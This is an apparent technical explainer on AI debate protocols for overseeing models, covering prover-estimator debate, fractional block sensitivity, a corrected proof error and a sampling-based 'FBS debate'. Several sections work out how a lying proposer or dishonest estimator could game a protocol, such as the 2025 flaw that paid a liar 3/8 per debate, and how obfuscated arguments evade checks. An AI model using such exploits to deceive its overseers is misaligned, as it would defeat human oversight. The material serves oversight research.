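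Brown-Cohen and colleagues defended this kind of requirement in the first version of their paper by pointing to scientific meta-analyses, whose authors routinely drop one study at a time to see whether the overall result changes. Li and colleagues add that an argument deserves suspicion if every step relies on fuzzy human judgement and one small mistake would invalidate the whole argument.

### Fractional block sensitivity

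The definition covers infinitely many distributions, so it doesn't immediately give a way to compute ρ. In the 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the smallest possible ρ equals the **fractional block sensitivity** of the aggregator at the correct answers. Complexity theorists had already used this quantity to study how many parts of an untrusted proof a randomised checker has to read.

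A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all flipped together, would change the aggregator's answer. Suppose a will is valid if the owner signed it and at least two of three witnesses confirm the signature, and all four subclaims are true. The owner's signature alone is a sensitive block, because without it the will is invalid. Any two witnesses' confirmations also form a sensitive block, but a single confirmation doesn't.

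Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large as possible under constraints that are also sums. Give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B ≥ 0, and

maximise the sum of all *w*_B, where for every subclaim *i* the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

For the will, the best solution puts a weight of 1 on the signature and ½ on each of the three pairs of witnesses. Each witness belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to the limit of 1. The total weight is 2.5.

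Every linear program has a dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ ≥ 0, and the task is to

minimise the sum of all *t*ᵢ, where the weights of the subclaims in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

The will needs a weight of 1 on the signature and ½ on each witness, which again totals 2.5. Both programs reach 2.5, so neither can do better, and ρ = 2.5. The dual weights also show how much each subclaim matters to the conclusion, with the signature counting twice as much as any witness.

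We can see why this number equals the stability bound by treating the estimator as drawing a random set of subclaims to be wrong about. Its error about the conclusion is the probability that this set is a sensitive block, and its error about subclaim *i* is the probability that the set contains *i*. To maximize its error about the conclusion while keeping every subclaim error small, the estimator should choose among sensitive blocks so that no subclaim appears too often, which is the problem the first program solves. If the optimal weights add up to *R*, the estimator can draw each block *B* with probability *w*_B/*R*. It is then always wrong about the conclusion, but wrong about each subclaim with probability at most 1/*R*. Conversely, dividing any estimator's block probabilities by its largest subclaim error gives weights that satisfy the program's constraints, so no estimator's ratio of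 conclusion error to largest subclaim error can exceed *R*.

### A vote, a close vote and a chain

For a majority vote, only the subclaims on the winning side matter. If there are *a* of these and *k* of them would have to be wrong to change the result, then ρ = *a*/*k*. Putting a weight of 1/*k* on each of the *a* subclaims in the dual proves this. For a conjunction, where all *q* subclaims must be true, one false subclaim is enough to change the result, so *k* = 1 and ρ = *q*. The table also gives 1/ρ⁴, the reward that an honest proposer can count on in a debate three levels deep.

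| Aggregator and true answers | Wrong answers needed to change the result | ρ | Honest reward at depth three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, two thirds in favour | A quarter of those in favour | 4 | 1/256 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 in favour | One | 50 | 1/6,250,000 |
| All 99 must be true, and are | One | 99 | About 1/96,000,000 |

The value is 4 for a large vote and 66/17, or about 3.9, for exactly 66 papers out of 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also get 4 in their own example, a majority of drug studies.

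So the same aggregator can be stable or fragile depending on how the vote came out. Stability also depends on whether the argument proves a claim or refutes it. If a conjunction fails because one particular subclaim is false, that subclaim is the only sensitive block, and ρ = 1. An argument that a pull request is broken because a named function is broken is therefore as stable as an argument can be, while an argument that all of its functions work has ρ equal to the number of functions.

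People normally write proofs, derivations and programs as conjunctions, and the protocol is of little use for these. For a correct proof with 1,024 steps, ten halvings give ρ = 2 and a guaranteed reward of 1/2¹¹, or 1/2,048. Two splits into 32 parts give ρ = 32 and a reward of 1/32,768, and a single split into 1,024 parts gives less than one millionth. Even halving, the best of these, does no better than a critic that guesses, which has a one in 1,024 chance of finding a single false step. Rearranging the tree can't help, because an error in any one of the 1,024 steps still overturns the conclusion.

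The proposer's best option is to find another argument for the same conclusion. For a pull request, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest good test coverage, so that the code probably works even if the estimator doubts each individual test. This lowers ρ only if the tests overlap. Suppose there are 200 tests and any important bug would make at least 20 of them fail. The debaters can agree to call the code correct unless at least 20 tests fail, which gives ρ = 200/20 = 10. If some important bug would make only one test fail, ρ is 200 again.

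### Why a dishonest estimator always pays

**Completeness** in prover-estimator debate means that an honest proposer receives an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the argument is ρ-stable at every split and the proposer can answer every subclaim. This holds whatever the estimator does and however much computation it has.

In the honest strategy, the proposer gives the right answer and a correct argument, always says truthfully whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and always picks the subclaim on which the estimator is furthest from the truth.

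If a true claim is in a tree of depth two, and each claim needs all four of its subclaims, then ρ = 4 and the proposer's guaranteed reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. To deny the proposer this reward, an estimator might give the true claim a probability of only 20%. It eventually has to abandon that position or contradict the judge. The table shows the proposer's average reward at each stage, depending on when the estimator gives in.

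| Estimator's behaviour | Initial reward | First split | Second split | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0156 |
| Accepts all subclaims at the first split | 0.0031 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0 | 0.0531 |
| Accepts them at the second split | 0.0031 | −0.0125 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0531 |
| Doubts them until the judge decides | 0.0031 | −0.0125 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0531 |

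In the last two rows, the estimator says at the first split that exactly one of the four subclaims is false. This supports its low estimate for the claim so well that the proposer, who objected that 20% was too low, loses a little in that round. But the estimator now gives each subclaim a 75% probability when it should give 100%, and the rewards are four times larger. It can correct the 75% at the next split and lose there, or spread the doubt over four smaller subclaims and lose when the judge rules, and its total loss is the same either way.

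The reason is a sum in which the middle terms cancel. Let *e*₂ be the estimator's error about the top claim, and *e*₁ and *e*₀ its errors about the subclaims that the proposer picks on the way down. As before, *r* = 1/ρ. The proposer picks the subclaim with the largest error, so stability says that the aggregator's answer at the first split is off by at most ρ × *e*₁ on average. The proposer's reward there is at least *r*² × (*e*₂ − ρ*e*₁), which equals *r*²*e*₂ − *re*₁. The second split gives at least *re*₁ − *e*₀ in the same way, and the judge's decision gives *e*₀. With the initial reward, the total is at least

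*r*³(1 − *e*₂) + (*r*²*e*₂ − *re*₁) + (*re*₁ − *e*₀) + *e*₀ = *r*³ + (*r*² − *r*³)*e*₂.

If the estimator moves its error down the tree, its loss falls at one level and rises by the same amount at the next. This leaves only *e*₂, its error about the original question, which can only increase the proposer's reward. The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains, so its best reply to an honest proposer is to give the right probability at the start. A deeper tree only adds more terms that cancel. This works only if the factor by which rewards grow from one round to the next matches ρ. If the agreed ρ is too small for the argument, an error can shrink on its way down faster than the rewards grow.

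The close vote loses this way. Suppose everyone agreed on ρ = 4, but each of three levels depends on 50 papers or findings out of 99. The estimator gives the true claim a probability of 0, then divides its doubt by 50 at every level without contradicting itself. Its error is 1/125,000 by the time the judge decides, so the honest proposer earns only that much, compared with a guaranteed 1/256 for an argument that really had ρ = 4. Against this estimator, the proposer would earn the full 1/256 by giving the wrong answer. An estimator that adapts would soon remove that reward, but the reward for the right answer would still be too small to guide training.

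The debaters could agree on ρ = 50 to admit such arguments. This restores the guarantee but sets it at 1/6,250,000 for everyone, including proposers with much better arguments.

### Knowing the answer to every subclaim

The honest strategy assumes that the proposer knows the right answer to any subclaim that might come up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *provable* for a class of models if a single model in the class can answer the original question, every subclaim in the tree and the questions at the bottom of the tree. The model doesn't have to answer them all in one debate, because each debate follows only one path through the tree.

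Sometimes the proposer has this knowledge automatically, since knowing that a conjunction is true means knowing that each of its parts is. But a proposer that knows a conjunction is false may not know which part is false. Suppose a number is composite and the proposer argues for this with the tree of intervals, claiming that one of them contains a factor. This argument is very stable, with ρ = 1. But the estimator can claim that no interval contains a factor, and the proposer can then win only by picking the interval that does. With four intervals at each split, a proposer that has to guess succeeds once in 4ᵈ debates. It would do better to present the Miller–Rabin calculation, whose steps it can carry out.

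In the discussion of his and Brown-Cohen's announcement, Irving explains why stability isn't enough by itself. A standard technique in complexity theory rewrites a problem using polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The value of such a polynomial at one point can be calculated from its values at many different groups of other points, so every claim has plenty of independent support. Irving calls this a silly way to get a stable argument. In general nobody can compute those values, so the requirement that the proposer can answer every subclaim rules out this technique.

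A proposer that can't tell whether the estimator's probability is right can always say that it is about right, and lose nothing. But it then has no way to penalize a dishonest estimator for denying it the initial reward.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Soundness limits the reward a proposer can get from wrong answers, and completeness guarantees an honest proposer a minimum reward. Theorem 6.2 combines these bounds to describe the result of training as a **Stackelberg equilibrium**, in which the proposer commits to the strategy that gives it the highest reward, given that the estimator will respond as well as it can. If the questions have stable arguments that the proposer can support, it answers nearly all the questions correctly in every such equilibrium.

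The proof compares two payoffs. Let γ (gamma) be the share of questions that the proposer gets wrong at equilibrium. By soundness, the estimator has a reply that holds the proposer to (1 − γ)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η on average, where η is the allowance for small errors in the probabilities. An honest proposer would earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. Trained models never reach an exact equilibrium, so suppose that each could still improve its average reward by up to α (alpha). The proposer's actual payoff is then at most α above the first figure and at most α below the second, and it follows that

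γ ≤ (η + 2α) × ρᵈ⁺¹.

With η set to ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ and no slack, the proposer is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions. Even a little slack can weaken this guarantee considerably, because its effect is multiplied by ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this factor is 256. If both models are within 0.0002 of their best possible rewards, on a scale where the judge's decision can be worth up to 1, the slack alone allows the proposer to be wrong about a tenth of the time. With ρ = 50, keeping that error rate would require training both models to within about 0.000000008 of their best possible rewards.

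The order of play also matters. The proposer can safely commit to honest answers first because they earn their reward against any estimator, but a good reply from the estimator has to be fitted to a particular proposer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommended training the estimator for several steps after each proposer step, so that the proposer always learns from debates against an estimator that has adapted to it.

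In 2025 they also suggested that developers could use the proposer's average payoff to tell whether training had worked. If the payoff stays clearly below the honest reward, the models have probably failed to find stable arguments that they can support. But a payoff near the honest reward is good evidence of right answers only if the estimator is close to its best reply, since a proposer can also get a high payoff by deceiving a weak estimator.

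### The error in the 2025 version

The 2025 version of the paper stated similar theorems with a different definition of stability, and its proof of the main theorem contained an error. Three researchers who later became Brown-Cohen's co-authors found and fixed the error, according to the corrected paper.

The old definition was a condition on the estimator's conditional probabilities, which depended on the answers drawn so far and which the 2025 rules carried into the next round. In the debate over four intervals, these rules gave the fourth interval a probability of 0 of being free of factors a quarter of the time, and a probability of 1 otherwise. The true probability is 3/4, whatever answers are drawn.

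A lying proposer can therefore always pick the fourth interval and bet against whichever number appears. It gains 3/4 on average when the number is 0, and 1/4 on average when it is 1, which comes to

¼ × ¾ + ¾ × ¼ = 3/8

per debate. That is many times the honest reward, and the proposer never learned anything about the factor.

The fix was to carry forward each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability instead. This rule change required a new definition of stability, which is stricter for the proposer in one respect.

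Suppose a claim depends on a majority of three papers, all of them right, and the estimator gives each a 10% chance of being wrong. If it treats these chances as independent, the probability that at least two papers are wrong is only 2.8%, much lower than the 10% for each paper. But the estimator could instead assume that papers are only wrong in pairs, with a 5% chance for each pair. Each paper still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance that a majority are wrong is now 15%. The 2025 definition excluded this case because it covered only small errors, and here, once one paper is wrong, the estimator's doubt about the next jumps to 50%. The 2026 definition uses only the overall 10% for each paper, so it includes this case, and ρ is 1.5.

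In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one where 90% confidence in each subclaim should give perhaps 95% confidence in the conclusion. The theorem in the first version accordingly required errors to at least halve from each level to the next. Under the corrected definition, no argument can meet that requirement. An estimator can always put a small probability on one complete set of errors that overturns the conclusion, which makes it as wrong about the conclusion as about any subclaim in the set. So ρ is at least 1 whenever the conclusion depends on the subclaims.

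In exchange, the 2026 rules let errors grow, and the rewards only have to grow as fast as the errors. The 2025 rules raised the rewards by a factor of at least 8/ε per round, where ε was the error an argument had to tolerate. With ε = 0.1, the factor is 80, and an honest proposer's reward in a debate three levels deep would have been one 41-millionth. For a two-thirds majority, the reward under the 2026 rules is 1/256.

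### Voting over independent evidence

If errors have to shrink, long chains fail unless they are converted. The first version offered a way to do this, which assumed that many separate pieces of evidence could replace every human judgement in the argument. Each piece had to point to the right answer with high probability, even given the results of all the others.

The conversion follows a method that John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The new argument computes each intermediate result several times from fresh evidence and takes a majority vote, which removes most of the errors at each level before they can accumulate. But the amount of evidence required grows exponentially with depth. If each vote needs 30 copies, an argument with three levels needs 30³ = 27,000 independent pieces of evidence for every judgement in the original.

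It also weakened the claim that the protocol was safe without stability. If the pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw, the majority can be wrong, and the debate then correctly establishes the answer to the wrong computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues said that the debate itself can't check for this. Brown-Cohen and Irving listed as an open problem whether a human judge, given three pieces of evidence, could tell if they were independent.

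The 2026 version drops the scheme, which would no longer help. An argument that needs ten claims to all be true has ρ = 10. If each claim is backed by a majority vote over 15 pieces of evidence, an estimator can overturn the conclusion by picking one claim at random and saying that eight of its 15 pieces, also chosen at random, are wrong. Each piece is then wrong with probability 1/10 × 8/15, or about 5.3%, and ρ rises to 18.75. The votes make the argument nearly twice as fragile because the corrected definition lets the estimator assume the worst possible correlation between errors.

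The protocol can still use a majority vote as an aggregator for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence, and it no longer assumes that those pieces are independent. If all the drug studies used the same faulty measurements, each subclaim of the form "this study is correct and supports the claim" is false. An estimator that suspects this can give a high probability to all the subclaims being false together. The agreed rule only has to give the right conclusion when every subclaim has its right answer. The corrected paper has no general method for putting other kinds of reasoning into this form.

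### Barnes's objection

Commenting on the 2025 announcement, Barnes said the technical work impressed her but should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods of this kind. She thought the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was a bit misleading and expected a new one in the next version, but the 2026 version kept it.

Her reason was that soundness had never been the difficulty, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem introduced in a 2020 post was to tell obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and delicate, and she didn't think the new protocol solved the post's examples. When another commenter asked what kind of claim might lack a stable argument, she answered that any argument in which errors can accumulate is "out", including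 a proof that needs all its steps. Under the corrected definition this is slightly too strong, because a conjunction is admissible with ρ = *q*. But with that ρ the debate is no better than guessing, so her point still holds.

Irving agreed, and he and Brown-Cohen had written in the announcement that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Pfau was less ready to concede, and expected the result to be news to the many people who, he thought, knew about obfuscated arguments and had seen them as a threat to soundness.

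Barnes saw two ways the problem might still be manageable. The first is that it may rarely arise, either because obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims are harder to construct than she had supposed, or because honest debaters usually have a short and stable argument. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her trials might have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also cited Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such a model may well translate a sentence correctly but have no short argument for its translation.

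Her other hope is a better protocol that could detect when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find any flaw in it. The two arguments about a large number differ in this way. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a lemma in the proof of the primality test is right, but they have no similar way to judge which interval contains a factor. A protocol that detected this difference would let a judge trust long arguments that seem fragile but that the debaters understand well. Prover-estimator debate doesn't detect it, since ρ depends only on the aggregator and the answers. A thousand lemmas give the same ρ whether or not the debaters could check them at a glance.

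People could measure how often stable arguments exist. Pfau proposed a test in which the debaters, but not the judge, can see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they debate whether that proof uses a certain other theorem. A dishonest debater may present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or elegant, much as a researcher does when giving advice about what to try next. Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in this test.

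For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues now suggest formal proofs written in Lean. If a debate has to examine a proof of a thousand steps, the proof is a conjunction with ρ = 1,000. But a program can check every step in moments, and the whole proof then counts as one true leaf. This removes the fragility from the arguments that suffer from it most. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the debaters meant by the original claim. There is also no such checker for chains of ordinary judgements, such as a legal argument in which every clause must hold.

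## Can the critic win by picking steps at random?

Suppose the proposer claims that a majority of 99 published papers support a modelling assumption, when only 49 do. It has to list the supporting papers, so its smallest lie is to list 50, including one that doesn't support the assumption. A critic that checks one of the 50 at random will probably miss that paper. But if the critic can win outright by showing that a single mistake would overturn the vote, the proposer can't risk such a close vote. If the agreed limit is ρ = 4, it has to list at least 66 papers. At least 17 of those don't support the assumption, and a random pick finds one of them about 26% of the time.

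Li and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in 2026 and called it FBS debate, after fractional block sensitivity, which equals ρ. The critic checks that the argument isn't too fragile and then picks the next subclaim at random. It doesn't have to find the error or estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true.

### The rules

1. The proposer answers the question yes or no.
2. It splits the claim into *q* subclaims and answers each of them. The aggregator must turn these answers into the answer the proposer is defending, or the proposer loses.
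3. The critic computes ρ from the aggregator and the proposer's answers. If the result is above the agreed limit, the proposer loses.
4. Otherwise the critic draws a subclaim at random, with higher odds for subclaims that matter more to the conclusion, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
5. After *d* splits, the judge decides the last subclaim. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

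In prover-estimator debate, the stability condition refers to the true answers, which the debaters may not know. Here the critic uses the proposer's claimed answers, so it can check stability during the debate and prove to others that an argument is too fragile. For the 50-paper list, it names each paper as a sensitive block with a weight of 1, for a total of 50. Anyone can confirm that these blocks are sensitive by switching one answer at a time and rerunning the aggregator, so a dishonest critic can't win by calling a stable argument fragile.

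The odds come from the weights in the dual linear program. For the will that needs the owner's signature and two of three witnesses, the weights were 1 for the signature and ½ for each witness. Dividing by the total of 2.5 gives odds of 40% for the signature and 20% for each witness. The critic therefore picks a false step 40% of the time, whether the signature is forged or two witnesses are lying.

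No other odds guarantee more than 40%. If the critic lowers the odds for the signature, it catches a forged signature less often. If it raises them, the three witnesses share less than 60%, so some pair of witnesses has less than 40% between them. The best guarantee for a single split is always 1/ρ.

Complexity theorists call this number randomised certificate complexity. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) defines it as the fewest queries that a certain kind of randomised verifier needs on average. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) instead uses the name for the shared value of the two linear programs, which differs from the original definition by a constant factor.

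### How a wrong answer gets caught

By the detection theorem, a proposer with a wrong answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy it uses. The proof traces the wrong answer down the tree.

Suppose the proposer is defending a wrong answer at some level, and its split has passed both checks. At least one of its answers to the subclaims must be false, because the aggregator returns the right answer whenever all the subclaims have their right answers. Correcting all the false answers at once would change the aggregator's result from the proposer's answer to the right one, so the false answers form a sensitive block.

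The critic doesn't know which block this is, but it gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the weights add up to at most ρ. So the critic draws a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the proposer is again defending a wrong answer, one level further down, so the same bound applies. After *d* levels, the proposer's answer to the last subclaim is wrong with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, in which case the judge rejects it. If the proposer fails a check on the way, it loses sooner.

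Under the completeness theorem, an honest proposer wins every debate if every split in its tree has a ρ within the limit and the proposer can answer every subclaim. It passes both checks, and its answer to the last subclaim is right whichever path the critic's draws take. It has to produce *d* splits and answer *q* subclaims in each.

### 293 debates instead of 970,299 leaves

Suppose the tree has three levels, each claim splits into 99 subclaims, and the limit is ρ = 4. A proposer defending a wrong answer then loses each debate with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. The chance of winning all *n* debates is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% at *n* = 293. The judge checks one leaf per debate, so 293 checks in total, compared with 99³ = 970,299 for the whole tree. The proposer writes 297 subclaims per debate, or at most 87,021 altogether.

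In general, reducing the chance of missing a wrong answer to ε takes about ρᵈ × ln(1/ε) debates. With six levels instead of three, a 99% chance of detection takes about 19,000 debates, while the tree has nearly a trillion leaves. A limit of ρ = 50 would allow the narrow vote of 50 papers out of 99, but then three levels need about 576,000 debates. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between permitting sensitive arguments and the computation needed to verify them.

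Most of the improvement over a blind critic comes from the fragility check. Without it, the proposer could use a vote with a single false answer at every level, and a critic that picked uniformly from all 99 subclaims would catch the proposer once in 970,299 debates. The check raises this to about once in 198 debates, because at least 17 answers at each level are false. The weighted draw skips the 33 papers that the proposer says don't support the claim, which improves the odds to about one in 59.

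The proposer may change its argument between debates, but this doesn't help it, because the guarantee holds for each debate separately as long as the critic picks steps at random again in each one.

In theory, one lost debate proves that the answer is wrong, because an honest proposer never loses if the judge makes no random mistakes. If the judge misjudges 1% of leaves, a correct answer would win all 293 debates only about 5% of the time. People would have to count losses instead. A correct answer would lose 1% of its debates and a wrong one at least 2.5%, and it takes roughly 1,500 debates to tell these rates apart with 99% confidence. The same problem arises if an honest proposer occasionally gets a subclaim wrong, because the critic may randomly pick that subclaim even though the main conclusion is right.

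### What the critic has to understand

The critic sets its odds of picking each step using only the aggregator and the proposer's stated answers. It has to take into account that the will depends more on the signature than on any one witness, but it doesn't have to judge whether the signature is genuine.

This takes away the advantage of an obfuscated argument, because the critic never tries to verify the steps and its odds don't depend on how hard they are to verify. To lower those odds, a dishonest proposer would have to keep the number of false steps small, which the fragility check prevents. In the debate about whether RSA-2048 is prime, all four intervals must be free of factors, so ρ is 4. The proposer loses at the first split if the agreed limit is lower than that. If the limit is 4, the split passes, but the critic does no better than blind guessing and would need about 4⁵¹² debates.

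The proposer still needs to know a great deal because it must answer all 99 subclaims at every level. A correct answer supported only by fragile arguments loses, just as a false one does. The sampling protocol therefore covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate and doesn't help with long proofs in which every step is essential.

### Guarantees for every question

For arguments within that class, the new guarantees are stronger.

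| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Proposer | Critic, by weighted draw |
| Penalty for wrong answers | Lower reward on average over many questions | At least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing on each question |
| Critic's strategy | Fitted to the proposer's strategy | The same against every proposer |
| Average advantage of honesty with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3 | About 1/256 | At least 1/64 |
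| Bound on the critic's computation | Grows with 2^(3*q*) and ρ^(2*d*+2) | One linear program per level, with up to 2^*q* constraints |

The advantages in the table assume that the judge's decision is worth at most 1 in prover-estimator debate, and that in the sampling protocol a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0.

A model with high average accuracy can still fail consistently on one kind of task. Suppose it writes correct pull requests except when they use a library that comes up in 1% of tasks. The theorem about prover-estimator debate allows a small share of wrong answers, which could all be pull requests that use this library. Under the sampling protocol, each of those pull requests has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of losing.

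Prover-estimator debate guarantees right answers at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the proposer commits to a strategy and the estimator adapts to it. Li and colleagues say that in their protocol honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that it is best whatever the other side does. This is exactly true for a proposer with a suitable argument, since honesty wins every debate. It is only approximately true for the critic, because a critic that knows which subclaim is false does better by picking it than by picking at random. Picking at random gives the critic a minimum chance of success that doesn't depend on the proposer. Over 293 debates that minimum is 99%, so against a wrong answer no other strategy could add more than one percentage point.

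Li and colleagues expect training towards dominant strategies to be much more stable than training towards a Stackelberg equilibrium, but they didn't train any models to test this. One reason to agree is that the critic doesn't need to learn anything about the proposer. If the aggregator is a simple rule, an ordinary program could compute the weights and make the draws, and only the proposer would need training. A trained critic might still find some errors much faster than the minimum, but the guarantee wouldn't depend on it.

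### The cost of finding the weights

The detection theorem doesn't limit how long the critic spends on the linear program. For a majority vote, swapping two listed papers doesn't change the problem, so at least one best solution treats all the papers equally. The critic can therefore write down a solution directly, for example 1/17 for each of 66 listed papers.

Without such symmetry, the program has one constraint for every sensitive block. Ten subclaims have 1,023 possible blocks, which a computer can handle easily, but 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* studies a related quantity, the largest number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. His algorithm starts from a table of the function's result for every possible input, and its running time grows roughly as the 2.3rd power of the table's size. Ignoring smaller factors, that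 is about ten million steps for ten subclaims and 10⁶⁹ for 99. He suggests checking first whether a function is symmetric, because that makes many slow tests unnecessary.

Instead of listing all the blocks, a solver can start with a few, compute weights for them, and look for another sensitive block whose total weight is below 1. If it finds one, it adds it and recomputes the weights. If it can show that none exists, it is finished. The amount of computation then depends mainly on how hard it is to find the lightest sensitive block.

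When all the weights are equal, the lightest block is the smallest set of answers whose reversal changes the conclusion. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied the search for such a set as a way to explain a model's decisions. For example, it could find the fewest changes that would get a rejected paper accepted. They proved that the search takes polynomial time for a perceptron, which is a weighted vote with a threshold, and for a flowchart that asks about each input at most once along any path. For neural networks with several layers, deciding whether a given number of changes is enough is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case.

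For a weighted vote, the search is easy because one can reverse the most influential answers first. Unequal weights turn the search into a knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly but easy to approximate closely. An approximation is enough for the critic, because weights whose total is 1% too high reduce its chance of success at each level by only about 1%.

The protocol is therefore practical for votes, flowcharts and small splits. It isn't clearly practical if the debaters ask a language model whether 99 pieces of evidence "taken together" support a conclusion, since that aggregator is a large neural network. Letting the proposer supply the weights wouldn't solve this, because the critic would still have to check that every sensitive block weighs at least 1. Li and colleagues assume that the aggregator is a simple and efficient algorithm, and their results are much less useful without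 this assumption.

### Why ten checks are not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that learns about human judgements only by asking for them one at a time can do much better. To make the result as strong as possible, they treat the judge and an honest critic as a single checker. The checker sees the whole tree, talks freely with the proposer and asks the human-judgement oracle up to *m* questions, choosing each after seeing the earlier answers.

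Suppose an argument has three levels of votes, with 66 of 99 subclaims true at every split that matters. The conclusion then rests on 66³ = 287,496 leaves. An adversary can make it false by changing 17 of the 66 true subclaims at the top level. Changing each of those requires changing 17 of the 66 true subclaims below it, and changing each of these requires changing 17 of the 66 true leaves below it, for a total of 17³ = 4,913 leaves. If the adversary chooses at random, each of the 287,496 leaves has about a one in 59 chance of being changed.

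A checker that asks about ten leaves will therefore find a changed one at most 17% of the time. Otherwise, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the conclusion were true, as long as the proposer says the same things either way. This limit applies to the average over the adversary's choices, so the checker must miss at least one set of 4,913 false leaves at least 83% of the time.

The general theorem says that some change of this kind makes the conclusion false but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most *m*/ρᵈ. A checker that errs with probability at most ε, whether the conclusion is true or false, needs

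*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. With ρ = 4, *d* = 3 and ε = 1%, that is at least 63, and the sampling protocol uses 293. The bound is *instance-wise*, which means that it applies to the tree for each particular question and not only to the hardest question of its kind. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan had already studied how such measures multiply when functions are nested, and their work gives the same ρᵈ for checking a fixed tree. The new theorem adds a proposer that tries to mislead the checker.

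The bound covers the judge's and critic's questions combined, so it doesn't set a minimum for human work. On the same tree, doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgement, but the debaters must go through all 970,299 leaves themselves. A critic that can predict human answers could also combine the two approaches by checking the sampled leaves itself and showing the judge only one it believes is false.

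### What could get around the bound

The proof assumes that every leaf has a different question. If all 99 subclaims rested on the same question, one answer would settle them all. Related questions can have a similar effect. If 40 of the papers used the same dataset, finding a fault in it would cast doubt on all 40. The proof excludes such links by letting the adversary change any leaf without affecting the others.

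The intervals in the primality debate show how much such connections can matter. With four intervals at each of 512 splits, the judge would need about 4⁵¹² questions according to the formula. Yet the judge can reject the false claim without asking any, by running the Miller–Rabin test. The bound doesn't apply because arithmetic determines the answers, so an adversary can't give a prime number a new factor.

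Chen and colleagues use this kind of structure in a protocol with a single model. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to ask the oracle only one question when the proposer has limited computing power. People's judgements don't come with such a formula. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the classical methods for single-prover proofs could be adapted, since this would essentially require reading the code behind human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about its structure would help.

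They also ask whether the critic could exploit the proposer's limited computing power. In the proof, the proposer makes the same statements when the conclusion is false as it would if the conclusion were true, however much computation that takes. A real model might not be able to stay this consistent, but nobody has yet designed a protocol of this kind that takes advantage of that weakness.

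## How much work is left for the judge, and is a second model needed?

In the earlier example with three levels of 99 papers, the sampling protocol needed 293 debates to catch a wrong answer with 99% probability. The judge decides one leaf in each debate, but each debate also contains three splits, and somebody has to confirm that the subclaims in each split support the claim above them. The 293 debates contain 879 splits with 87,021 subclaims in total, so the judge could easily spend more time on the splits than on the leaves.

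### Splits, leaves and repeated debates

When the proposer splits a claim into subclaims about 99 papers, the judge has to check that these are all the published papers in the area, because the proposer could have left out thirty that disagree. The judge also has to check the wording of the subclaims. If each subclaim is only that a paper mentions the assumption, a majority of true subclaims doesn't support the original claim. Li and colleagues make this easier by letting the aggregator reject splits that may be correct but are hard to check. They argue that the aggregator is still useful as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid splits.

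Two further rules could reduce how much the judge reads. If the proposer has to reuse any split it has already presented, the judge reads the top split once, at most 66 splits on the second level and at most 293 on the third, for a total of at most 360 instead of 879. Alternatively, the judge could read a split only when the critic objects to it, and the judge's ruling on that objection could end the debate. A dishonest critic would then lose by objecting to a good split, and the judge would make one check per debate, of either a split or a leaf. But the critic would have to recognise a misleading split, which is harder than drawing a subclaim at random.

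The number of debates needed depends on their purpose. Checking a single answer requires repeating the debate on the same question. Training can use a different question each time, and needs only enough debates for honest answers to visibly earn more than wrong ones. The following estimates use the same tree with ρ = 4 and require a difference in average reward of at least twice the sampling error. Under the sampling protocol, a proposer that always lies loses at least one debate in 64, and the difference reaches this size after about 250 debates. In prover-estimator debate, an honest proposer earns 1/256 per debate. A liar that bets only on the last subclaim earns nothing on average, but its reward varies so much between debates that the same test takes about 4,400 debates. Each of those debates uses one decision by the judge.

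Doubly-efficient debate has no splits to confirm, since the proposer writes out every step. People still have to approve the instructions for the computation, but only once. A single debate with a single human judgement is enough if human answers are fixed. If they vary, a disputed step can require about 20 million answers from human raters, and the debaters have to simulate even more. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives a sample size that is enough for both debaters to estimate every probability accurately. For a computation of 1,000 steps with the lowest sensitivity considered there, *K* = 1, this is about 50 million simulated answers per debater at each step that needs human judgement.

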